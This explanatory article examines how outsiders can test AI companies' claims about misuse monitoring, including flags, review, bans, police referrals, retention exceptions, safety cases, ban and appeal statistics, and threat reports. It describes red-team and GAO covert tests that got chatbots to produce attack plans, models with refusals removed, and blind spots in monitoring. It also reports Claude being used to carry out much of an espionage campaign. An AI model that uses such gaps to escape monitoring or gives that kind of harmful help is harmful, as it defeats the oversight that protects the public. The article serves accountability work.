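# Checking AI companies' claims about misuse monitoring without access to their logs

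## How misuse monitoring works and what companies claim about it

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbid using their products to plan violence, develop weapons or produce sexual images of children, among other things. They say they look for such use and act on it. Misuse monitoring is a company's use of software and human reviewers to detect and handle harmful use of its AI product. Safeguards are any measures meant to stop harmful use, including misuse monitoring, a model's refusal to answer, filters and account bans.

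Most of the evidence of how well monitoring works is in the company's logs, which record prompts, responses, automatic flags and review decisions. Almost nobody outside the company can read them, so regulators, journalists and researchers have to start from public statements, which tend to combine several activities in one sentence. For example, a company may say that it detects and bans people who plan violence. That may be true of everyone it caught, but it doesn't show how many people the company missed, whether banned users returned, or whether anyone told the police.

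### From a prompt to a police report

Suppose a man with an ordinary ChatGPT account spends several evenings describing a grudge against a former employer, then asks for help with an attack on the workplace. The model either answers or refuses. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while allowing neutral questions with a factual or historical purpose. No employee takes part in a refusal, and it does not by itself alert anyone to the man. The log records his prompt and the response. He sees the refusal and perhaps also a warning, a blocked response or a bar on sharing the chat, which OpenAI lists on its help page for individual users. Outsiders cannot see his conversation, but they can open their own accounts and ask similar questions.

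Software scans conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI says it uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. A flag is a mark that one of these tools puts on a conversation or account to indicate possible misuse. Flags are separate from refusals, so a model can refuse a request without any flag, or answer a question that a classifier flags a moment later. In the second case, the system records the classifier's output in the log, and the user may notice nothing.

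How often monitoring raises a flag depends on a threshold that the company sets. A low threshold raises recall, the share of actual misuse that monitoring catches. It usually lowers precision, the share of flags that turn out to be actual misuse, because it also flags more harmless users, such as novelists and worried relatives. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised the Canadian government in February that the company would periodically reassess its thresholds for violent activity, but she did not say what they were.

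After a flag, a person may read the exchange. According to OpenAI, trained staff look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then decide whether the activity breaks the rules or points to real violence, needs closer review, or can be dismissed. A full log would record that decision and the reason for it. In its account of work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says that expert review occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse. User reports can also bring a chat to reviewers, but only if somebody has seen it. Reviewers can therefore correct false alarms far more easily than misses.

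Enforcement begins once the company has confirmed misuse. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately, and that it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The man loses access and can appeal, but his former employer is not told. If he wins the appeal, OpenAI says it reverses the action, so a published total of bans may include some that were later reversed.

The last stage is referral, in which a company reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's investigators assess risk against structured criteria, and the company notifies law enforcement in the small group of cases where conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Most bans, including bans for violence, do not lead to a referral. The law separately requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children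 (NCMEC). A large number of referrals may therefore result from this legal duty rather than from how the company judges threats of violence.

Regulators can see only what a company volunteers or the law compels it to disclose about its misuse monitoring. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave British government researchers prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models, and that Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier system. Such access lets researchers test how a classifier responds to prompts, but they would need the company's logs to check how its reviewers handled a real user.

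### What the log holds and why it stays closed

Businesses can build OpenAI's models into their own software through an API (application programming interface). OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its abuse monitoring logs for the API may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. The company keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

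Anthropic says in *How long do you store my data?* that when a user with a consumer account deletes a chat, the company removes it from its storage within 30 days. If its systems have flagged the chat as a breach of policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

These periods limit what anyone could learn even from a fully open log. Flagged conversations tend to be kept, while those the software missed are more likely to be deleted on the ordinary schedule. Somebody who arrives a year later can check whether many of the flags were correct but will struggle to measure what share of misuse the software caught, since the missed cases may no longer exist. Once Anthropic has deleted a two-year-old conversation and kept its score, nobody can check the score against the text.

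Companies have three main reasons for keeping logs closed. The most important is privacy. O'Leary wrote that there are hundreds of millions of users and that the vast majority use the tools responsibly. Business customers also have legal duties, and Anthropic's customers told the company that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The second reason is trade secrecy. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that not every party needs all of them. The third is that a list of what monitoring misses would help attackers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had the same concern when it tested four chatbots in 2026 and withheld its prompts.

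Companies can cite privacy for withholding what people wrote, trade secrecy for withholding the design of their tools, and the concern about attackers for withholding thresholds and unfixed weaknesses. None of these is much of a reason to withhold how many flags a broad category of misuse produced in a quarter, how many of those flags a person reviewed, or how many appeals succeeded.

### Where monitoring may not reach

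AI companies keep little or no log of some traffic. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for approved business customers, the company discards prompts and responses after processing them. Safety software still runs, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing systems evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks show only across several. OpenAI's remedy is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays either in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but sees the text only if the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI can act on the alert but cannot tell from its own records whether the alert was correct.

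OpenAI's documentation now lists this option next to several others. Under one of them, Safety Retention, the company can, after written notice, withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model and have people review the content its classifiers flag. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, whichever option the customer has chosen.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be retained for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The company argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns can be detected only when classifiers analyze many requests together. It adds that by default none of its staff can read the retained conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens one. That log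 doesn't show whether the classifiers detected the misuse they should have.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches to data retention has narrowed since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted them in August. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to be phased in from the autumn. The system lets customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends flags straight to them, without requiring review by Anthropic staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that customers must now provide the staff to handle alerts. A claim that trained reviewers examine flagged conversations means something different under this system, because the reviewers work for the organisation being monitored.

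According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can for now use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their internal business applications, though real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply. Yet Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it is "not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data. By Anthropic's own reasoning, monitoring of these customers is weaker until the new system reaches them. A checker should ask how much traffic falls under the exception.

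Resale through cloud providers also raises the question of who monitors use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from several makers through a service called Bedrock. In April 2026, AWS told customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock did not store their prompts or pass them to the model makers, and that its abuse detection was automatic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows storage or review in certain limited circumstances. Under the June rule, however, Bedrock customers using Anthropic's most capable models must turn on retention, and the data stays with AWS. If a customer instead uses Anthropic's own platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data. Two firms can therefore run the same Claude model in the same cloud while different companies hold their logs.

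Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, says in its documentation that its own staff analyse prompts and completions for harmful content. Managed customers can apply to change this arrangement. Microsoft conceded in 2025 guidance that without human review "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate".

Misuse monitoring does not cover downloadable models that people run on private hardware. The developer never receives these users' prompts, so it cannot flag misuse or ban accounts. The models' refusals are not a reliable safeguard either, because users can obtain versions with the refusal mechanism switched off. Officials demonstrated versions of this kind to members of Congress in 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

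### Making a statement checkable

Most public statements about monitoring describe rules or intentions. OpenAI, for example, says it has "a zero-tolerance policy for using our tools to assist in committing violence". No incident of misuse could disprove this, because a company can have such a policy and enforce it badly.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the AI Security Institute first asks developers to rewrite a line from a usage policy as a requirement. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to use it for them. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

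An outsider can make any published statement testable by specifying six things: the product, the type of misuse, the stage, the measure, the period, and the evidence that would refute the claim. The product matters because ChatGPT on a personal account and an OpenAI model behind a bank's zero-retention contract are monitored differently. The measure should be a quantity with a stated denominator, since the company chooses which cases it confirms, and 95% of confirmed cases is very different from 95% of actual cases. The period matters because models, thresholds and retention rules change within months. Before looking at any results, the checker writes down what evidence would refute the claim. The checker also removes words such as "aim to", "may" and "typically" at this point, or replaces them with a number, because they excuse any single failure.

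The table applies the method to five claims paraphrased from OpenAI's April statement. In every row, the product is ChatGPT on personal accounts, the misuse is planning violence, and the period is one calendar quarter. The numbers are placeholders for figures the company would have to supply.

| Stage | Typical claim | Checkable version | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer | The model refuses requests that could meaningfully enable violence | The model withheld usable help in 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests | Repeated tests from ordinary accounts that obtain usable help more than 1% of the time |
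| Automatic flag | Automated systems identify concerning activity at scale | Software flagged 90% of harmful conversations known from another source | A set of such conversations, fewer than 90% of them with a flag in the log |
| Human review | Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context | A person decided 95% of flagged cases within two days | Log entries with flags but late or missing decisions |
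| Enforcement | The company aims to revoke access immediately | 99% of users lost access within an hour of the decision to ban | Time stamps showing longer delays, or banned accounts that still work |
| Referral | The company notifies police of imminent and credible risks | Every case that reviewers rated imminent and credible led to a report within a day | One such rating without a report, or a police force with no trace of a report |

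Outsiders can fully check only the first row. Checking the others requires information from inside the company or from a third party such as the police, although a tester can at least notice when an account that should have lost access still works.

### Two statements taken apart

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to O'Leary, software had flagged the account and reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to law enforcement, but OpenAI chose only the ban because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The dispute is therefore about the last stage, the decision whether to refer. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a case can qualify for referral even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. In her February letter, O'Leary wrote that under the new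 rules OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it discovered the account today.

The statement is clear about the product, the type of misuse and the stage, and the period it covers starts no later than the date of the letter. It is harder to refute, because it is about what would happen in a case that is already over. Anyone who rereads the file knows how the case ended and will want to refer it to the police, whatever the criteria are. A fair check would remove the identifying details, mix the file with others of similar seriousness, and give them all to reviewers who have the new written criteria but do not know which case is which. If the reviewers do not refer the account, the statement is false. The check would also show how many of the other files they refer. O'Leary gave no such number, and without one it is impossible to tell whether the new criteria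 identify dangerous accounts more accurately or just lead to more referrals.

People without access to the file can instead test whether OpenAI has referred accounts showing comparable warning signs since February 26, 2026. A later attack by someone whom OpenAI had banned on similar evidence but not reported would be strong evidence that it has not. A year without such an attack would be only slight evidence that it has, since these attacks are rare. The words "if it were discovered" also limit the claim to accounts that OpenAI detects, and a better referral rule does nothing about the others. O'Leary acknowledged in the same letter that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

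GAO obtained attack plans from Claude and three other chatbots, as its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes. Anthropic replied that it assumes any one of its safeguards can fail, and so uses several layers of them to improve the chances of preventing misuse, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

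The first half of the claim, that any safeguard can fail, cannot be disproved by a bypass, meaning a case in which a user obtains what a safeguard was meant to withhold. It is also widely accepted, and GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already reported that no AI system can be fully secured. The second half, that the layers together stop much more than any one of them, is the part worth testing.

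How much protection extra layers of monitoring add depends on how often they miss the same requests. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same disguise fools all of them, the combined miss rate stays at one in ten, and the second and third layers add nothing. The useful measure is therefore the share of conversations in which Claude gave harmful help that a later layer flagged, along with how soon enforcement followed. A claim about these figures can be tested if it specifies one Claude product, one type of misuse and one quarter. A series of test accounts that obtained forbidden help and stayed open without being flagged would be evidence against it. GAO's published results cannot settle the question for Claude because the agency did not disclose which chatbot produced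 which result.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A claim about layers combines several smaller claims, which engineers can set out in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The rest of the AI Security Institute's scheme leads towards a safety case. After stating the requirement, the developer lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they suffice, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence, and it sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

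The most detailed use of the scheme came within months, from a team that included members of the institute. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through the argument for an invented developer. Their top claim is that, with safeguards in place, an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

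- The assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices along one specified route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the added risk along that route remains below the threshold.
- The safeguards do stay in place and keep working for as long as the product is available.

The evidence for the second claim comes from measuring effort. The developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each member fulfils and how many hours it takes. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty, which it estimates from a separate team's attempts to get new accounts. The penalty puts a number on the effect of bans, which companies usually describe in words. If a tester needs five hours and would have incurred three bans, each adding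 four hours, the total is 17 hours.

Another model estimates risk by combining the chance that a novice succeeds after a given number of hours of work with an estimate of how long novices will persist. It then compares the result with the risk if the assistant did not exist. The persistence estimates come from expert judgement, which makes them the least certain part of the calculation. The case covers only assistants offered through an API and novices with less than $30,000, so it is of little use for assessing state-backed groups or downloadable models.

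The format shows outside checkers which assumptions they can challenge. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that its red team is more competent, on average, than real novices. A test run from ordinary accounts without the company's knowledge can challenge that assumption if an amateur gets past the safeguards in much less time than the red team needed. GAO's result of under 12 hours on each chatbot is roughly this kind of measurement, although it covers the whole planning exercise and not just the time spent getting past safeguards. The third claim, that monitoring kept working through the life of a product, is much harder to test from outside because checking it requires access to the monitoring records.

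*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help with serious harm. In a control case, it argues that safeguards contain the risk from a model that could. Only the control case depends on misuse monitoring, so a company that switches from an inability case to a control case when it releases a stronger model is relying more on its monitoring, even if the wording of its public statements stays the same.

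## Reading company safety reports and their numbers

Most of the evidence that AI companies publish about misuse appears in transparency pages, threat reports and system cards. A transparency page gives counts of events over a period, such as banned accounts or reports to the authorities. A threat report describes specific operations that the company says it stopped. A system card accompanies a new model and gives the results of safety tests, most of which the developer ran before release. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents to regulators.

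System cards have the least to do with monitoring. A card may show how often a model refused harmful prompts or how often a classifier recognised them, but the developer chose the prompts. Developers also publish cards when they release models, not on a regular schedule. OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, lists an addendum for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. Test results for a new model do not show how well OpenAI's reviewers handled real users that autumn.

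Transparency pages cover real users, but only those the company noticed. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. It also lists 794 government requests for user data, 28 of them emergencies. These requests come from authorities already interested in a user, so they are different from referrals, in which OpenAI reports a user to the police on its own initiative. The page doesn't give the number of users OpenAI referred to the police.

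### More than 200 police referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The figure mattered because OpenAI had promised to improve this stage of its monitoring after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the announcement omitted the countries and agencies that received the referrals, the split between threats to particular people and broader plots, any arrests or charges that followed, the totals for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations behind the figure.

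OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals come to about one per million users at most. OpenAI might refer only the most serious cases, or it might overlook most of them, and the figure fits both explanations equally well.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals help. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The case is useful to a checker because police and courts keep their own records of it and can confirm that OpenAI made a referral.

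This case is weaker support for the third-quarter figure. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, so his detention began around June 20. If the referral led to the arrest, OpenAI made it in the second quarter, and it isn't one of the 200. Two cases that the company picked also can't show how the typical referral turned out.

OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, a period that includes the quarter with the 200 referrals. OpenAI says the report will contain anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but it has not committed itself to any particular measure. For outsiders to check its claims about violence, the report would need at least these figures:

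- The number of conversations and accounts that OpenAI's software scanned, by product, and how much traffic it did not scan or keep.
- The number of flags for violence, the share that a person reviewed, the time this took, and the share that reviewers confirmed.
- An estimate of how much misuse the software missed, with a margin of error and an account of how OpenAI arrived at it.
- The number of bans for violence, how many led to a referral, and how many OpenAI reversed on appeal.
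- Referrals by month, country, type of agency and type of threat, with those that the law requires counted separately.
- What the police did with the referrals, including how many they judged unfounded and how many they never answered.
- The number of attackers whose accounts OpenAI found only after the police or the press had named them.
- The date of every change to thresholds, referral criteria or definitions.

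The last item already matters for the first edition. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the October post also announced new safeguards. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures were to start rolling out within weeks, well into the period the report will cover. If referrals fall in December, there could be fewer dangerous users, or more chats could be ending before anyone has typed enough to justify a referral. Monthly figures with the dates of the changes would help to separate the two causes.

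None of these figures would identify a user if OpenAI grouped small countries together. The estimate of missed misuse is the hardest to produce, and without it readers can learn little from the others about how well monitoring works.

### Why a count cannot show effectiveness

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations in a quarter and 1,000 of them are misuse. Its software has a recall of 90%, so it catches 900 and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations, which is 99,999. Of the 100,899 conversations it flags in total, 900 are misuse, so its precision is about 0.9%.

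So more than 99 flags in 100 are false alarms, even though the software classifies almost every conversation correctly. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the quarter's flags take about 8,400 hours. This gives the company a strong reason to raise its threshold, even though it will then miss more misuse.

Now suppose that misuse is ten times as common and the software still catches 900 cases.

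| | 1,000 cases of misuse | 10,000 cases of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Misuse caught | 900 | 900 |
| Misuse missed | 100 | 9,100 |
| False flags | 99,999 | 99,990 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Recall | 90% | 9% |

The company could publish the sentence "We detected and acted on 900 cases of misuse this quarter" in both cases, even though it caught nine in ten instances of misuse in the first and fewer than one in ten in the second. Publishing the number of flags and the precision as well wouldn't help, because they are nearly the same in both cases. The cases differ in prevalence, the share of all use that is misuse, which the company cannot learn from its flags alone.

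A company can estimate prevalence by having people read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. In a sample of 100,000, reviewers would expect to find about nine missed cases if misuse were common and most likely none if it were rare. That is enough to tell the two situations apart, but not to measure recall precisely. The work is expensive, and strangers must read private conversations that nothing had marked as suspicious. A company can reduce both the expense and the intrusion by sampling more heavily among conversations that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling and still samples some of the rest.

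The same arithmetic explains why a classifier can look better in a system card than it performs in real use. If a developer tests this software on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it will catch 900 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag about one harmless prompt, so its precision in the test is 99.9%. Its precision is much lower in real use because misuse makes up only one in 100,000 real conversations, compared with half of the test. A reader of a system card should therefore look for the false-flag rate and ignore any precision figure from a balanced test.

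### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes counts for a stage that OpenAI's page doesn't cover. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The number of appeals for the 2026 period comes from a Chinese technology outlet's account of the same page, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). The percentages are calculated from the counts.

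| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans of Claude accounts rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Claude may have gained many users, the same people may have repeatedly opened new accounts, or Anthropic may have lowered its thresholds or found better ways to detect misuse. The total doesn't show which of these explains the rise, or how many bans involved dangerous behaviour. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial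 terms and its supported regions policy (Anthropic, 2026), so a ban for using Claude from an unsupported country can count the same as a ban for trying to build a weapon.

If nearly all the bans were justified, nearly all the appeals should fail, so the low success rate of appeals doesn't support 新智元's claim that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than let one offender through. The change over time is more worrying for Anthropic. Roughly 3.5% of banned users appealed, about the same share as in the previous half-year, but their success rate tripled. Either Anthropic banned more people by mistake or it became more willing to admit its mistakes.

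The appeals also allow a rough estimate of how many bans were wrong. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. If the error rate among people who appealed held for everyone, there would be 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number may well be lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but it could be higher if reviewers rejected good appeals. A blind second review of a few thousand randomly chosen bans would make the estimate much more precise, though it wouldn't measure how many users Anthropic should have banned and didn't.

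Counts of child abuse material have a similar problem. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. It mentioned only hash-matching as a detection method for the first period, but for the second it also listed classifiers, which can find images that nobody has catalogued yet. At least part of the increase may therefore come from better detection rather than more abuse material.

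One recent figure from Anthropic does have a denominator. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company estimated that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so an estimate in such a filing is more credible than one in a blog post. But a share of revenue doesn't measure how common misuse is. All of a large customer's revenue may count because of a few employees, and a dangerous person with a free account adds nothing to the figure.

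The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report how they moderate content, using a standard template that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. These indicators are closer to what a checker needs than a count of bans. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA, and Anthropic remarks that the template does not always suit such a service. The report covers May to December 2025, while the company's own count of bans starts in July, so a reader can't use one to check the other.

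### What a threat report lets outsiders confirm

Threat reports contain much more detail than counts do, and some of the activity they describe leaves traces outside the product. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

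Anyone can check much of this. Domain records show when somebody registered the institute's website, which OpenAI dates to February 2025. OpenAI looked at 36 articles linked to the site's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. It does not explain how it chose the 36, but a reader can pick another sample and search for the sentences online. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The original, by three other people, is on the Migration Policy Institute's website. The social media posts and Telegram channels were also public, so researchers who looked before the platforms removed them could count the followers themselves.

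Readers have to take OpenAI's word for the rest. Only the company could see that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and told ChatGPT to remove signs of their native language. OpenAI calls the Russian origin of the accounts "very likely" but does not publish the evidence. Outsiders also cannot establish that ChatGPT wrote a particular LinkedIn post.

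The two sets of facts overlap less than a reader might expect. OpenAI says its models did not generate the website's articles, yet those articles provide the strongest public evidence. A journalist who confirms all 34 copied articles has shown that the institute was a sham, but not that Russians ran it or that OpenAI's monitoring worked. OpenAI also says it could not determine how several real people in Israel, who seem to have represented the institute, were connected to the operators.

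The dates and numbers that OpenAI left out matter more for judging its monitoring than the story does. OpenAI says it banned the accounts "recently", but not how many there were, when they first used ChatGPT, or how long they had been active before anyone noticed. It says the investigation began with AI-generated social media posts, but not whether its software or somebody outside the company flagged them. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI stopped the campaign in its first week, which would be a success for monitoring, or learned of it from a tip after a year, which would look more like a failure.

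The operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) are easier for reporters to investigate because they involved people outside the company. An Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Editors who dealt with these journalists have their own emails. A Russian operation recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake think tank, apparently without telling them who was behind it, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The recruits could tell a reporter who hired them, what they were paid to do and when the work started. The reporter could then use the start date to begin estimating how long the operation ran before OpenAI acted.

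Anthropic's November 2025 report on what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign gave outsiders much less evidence to check. Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, had broken into a few, and had the AI do 80% to 90% of the work. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which defenders can look for in their own systems. The security industry routinely publishes them, and including them would have let other companies find out whether the same group had attacked them.

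There are reasons to withhold such details. Victims may not want to be identified, and by Anthropic's account the attackers relied largely on common, freely available tools, whose traces would not identify them. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so some people outside the company could compare its account with their own records. The public has not seen the results of any such comparison. Even with a full list of indicators, researchers could have confirmed only that the intrusions took place. The report's best-known claim, that Claude did most of the work, rests on Anthropic's logs. Shortly after publication, Anthropic corrected another detail that depended on those logs. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI had made thousands in total, often several per second. Outsiders might have doubted the original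 figure, but they would have needed the logs to find the correct one.

The choice of cases also limits what threat reports can show. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has identified. It also says that it disrupted the activity in each case, which is bound to be true of a collection of disrupted operations. Because the report includes only operations that Anthropic caught, the near-absence of its most capable models is only weak evidence that criminals are not using them. It could equally mean that the people who do are harder to catch.

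A single company also sees only part of an operation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI described groups that appeared to combine several companies' models. One of them, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other firms' video generators. OpenAI could ban it again, but whether the videos appeared depended on the other firms' safeguards. Returning groups are worth looking for in any threat report because they are among the few signs of how long a ban lasts.

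### From counts to prevalence on social media

Social media companies faced the problem of counts before AI companies did. In its first enforcement report, in May 2018, Facebook, now Meta, said it had removed 2.5 million pieces of hate speech in a quarter, but it did not estimate how much remained. It already had a better measure for nudity and pornography, estimating that seven to nine of every 10,000 views of content on Facebook were of such material that broke its rules. The company makes this kind of estimate by having reviewers judge a random sample of views, including views of posts that nobody has reported.

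Facebook extended the method to hate speech in 2020. Between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2021, removals rose from 22.1 million to 31.5 million, while the prevalence of hate speech fell from 10 or 11 views in 10,000 to about five. A reader who saw only the removals might have concluded that hate speech was getting worse. YouTube began publishing a similar figure, its "violative view rate", in April 2021. The rate was 16 to 18 views in 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020.

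Readers still had to trust the companies' sampling and their reviewers. Meta therefore hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria and presented them fairly in all material respects. The audit makes invented or careless numbers much less likely. But Meta set the criteria, so if its definition of hate speech left out something most people would find hateful, the figure could pass the audit and still be too low.

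The audits under the DSA instead check whether platforms meet their obligations under the Act, which include assessing risks, handling complaints and publishing moderation data. Platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, must pay for an independent audit once a year. The auditor may sample internal records and gives an opinion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The Act does not require an estimate of prevalence, so a platform can pass on every point even if no one has checked how much harmful content its users see.

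AI companies could use the same method to sample conversations instead of views, but the result would be less informative about the gravest kinds of misuse. Meta and YouTube count views because a hateful post does more harm the more people see it, but a single conversation that helps someone plan an attack can do enormous harm even if only that person sees it. Prevalence would be a good measure of common misuse such as fraud. For rare and severe misuse, a company would also need seeded tests, in which it places known harmful-looking cases in real traffic and counts how many its monitoring catches.

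### Rankings based on public documents

Few readers have time to read all these documents for every company, but several organisations review them and publish rankings. Seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts used public material, such as research papers, model documentation and benchmark results, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

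An index of this kind is good at showing what companies have and have not disclosed. It can establish that Mistral has published no full safety framework, or that several companies have weakened earlier promises, because these claims can be checked against published documents. Its indicators stay mostly the same between editions, so it can also reveal changes that a company would prefer not to publicize.

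The Future of Life Institute's index is a poor guide to whether monitoring works, because none of its 37 indicators measures how much misuse a company catches. The institute lists OpenAI's regular reports on disrupted operations among the company's strengths. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but they have all the gaps described above. A company also loses points if it doesn't answer the institute's survey, since answering is one of the indicators. A company with weak monitoring and thorough paperwork could therefore outrank one with strong monitoring that publishes nothing.

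The panel's judgement adds some uncertainty, because each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a wide split. The index found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, and it concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The same caution applies to a grade that rests largely on company documents. A C+ for Anthropic is not evidence that Claude would refuse a dangerous request, or that anyone would notice if it complied.

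## Covert testing with ordinary accounts

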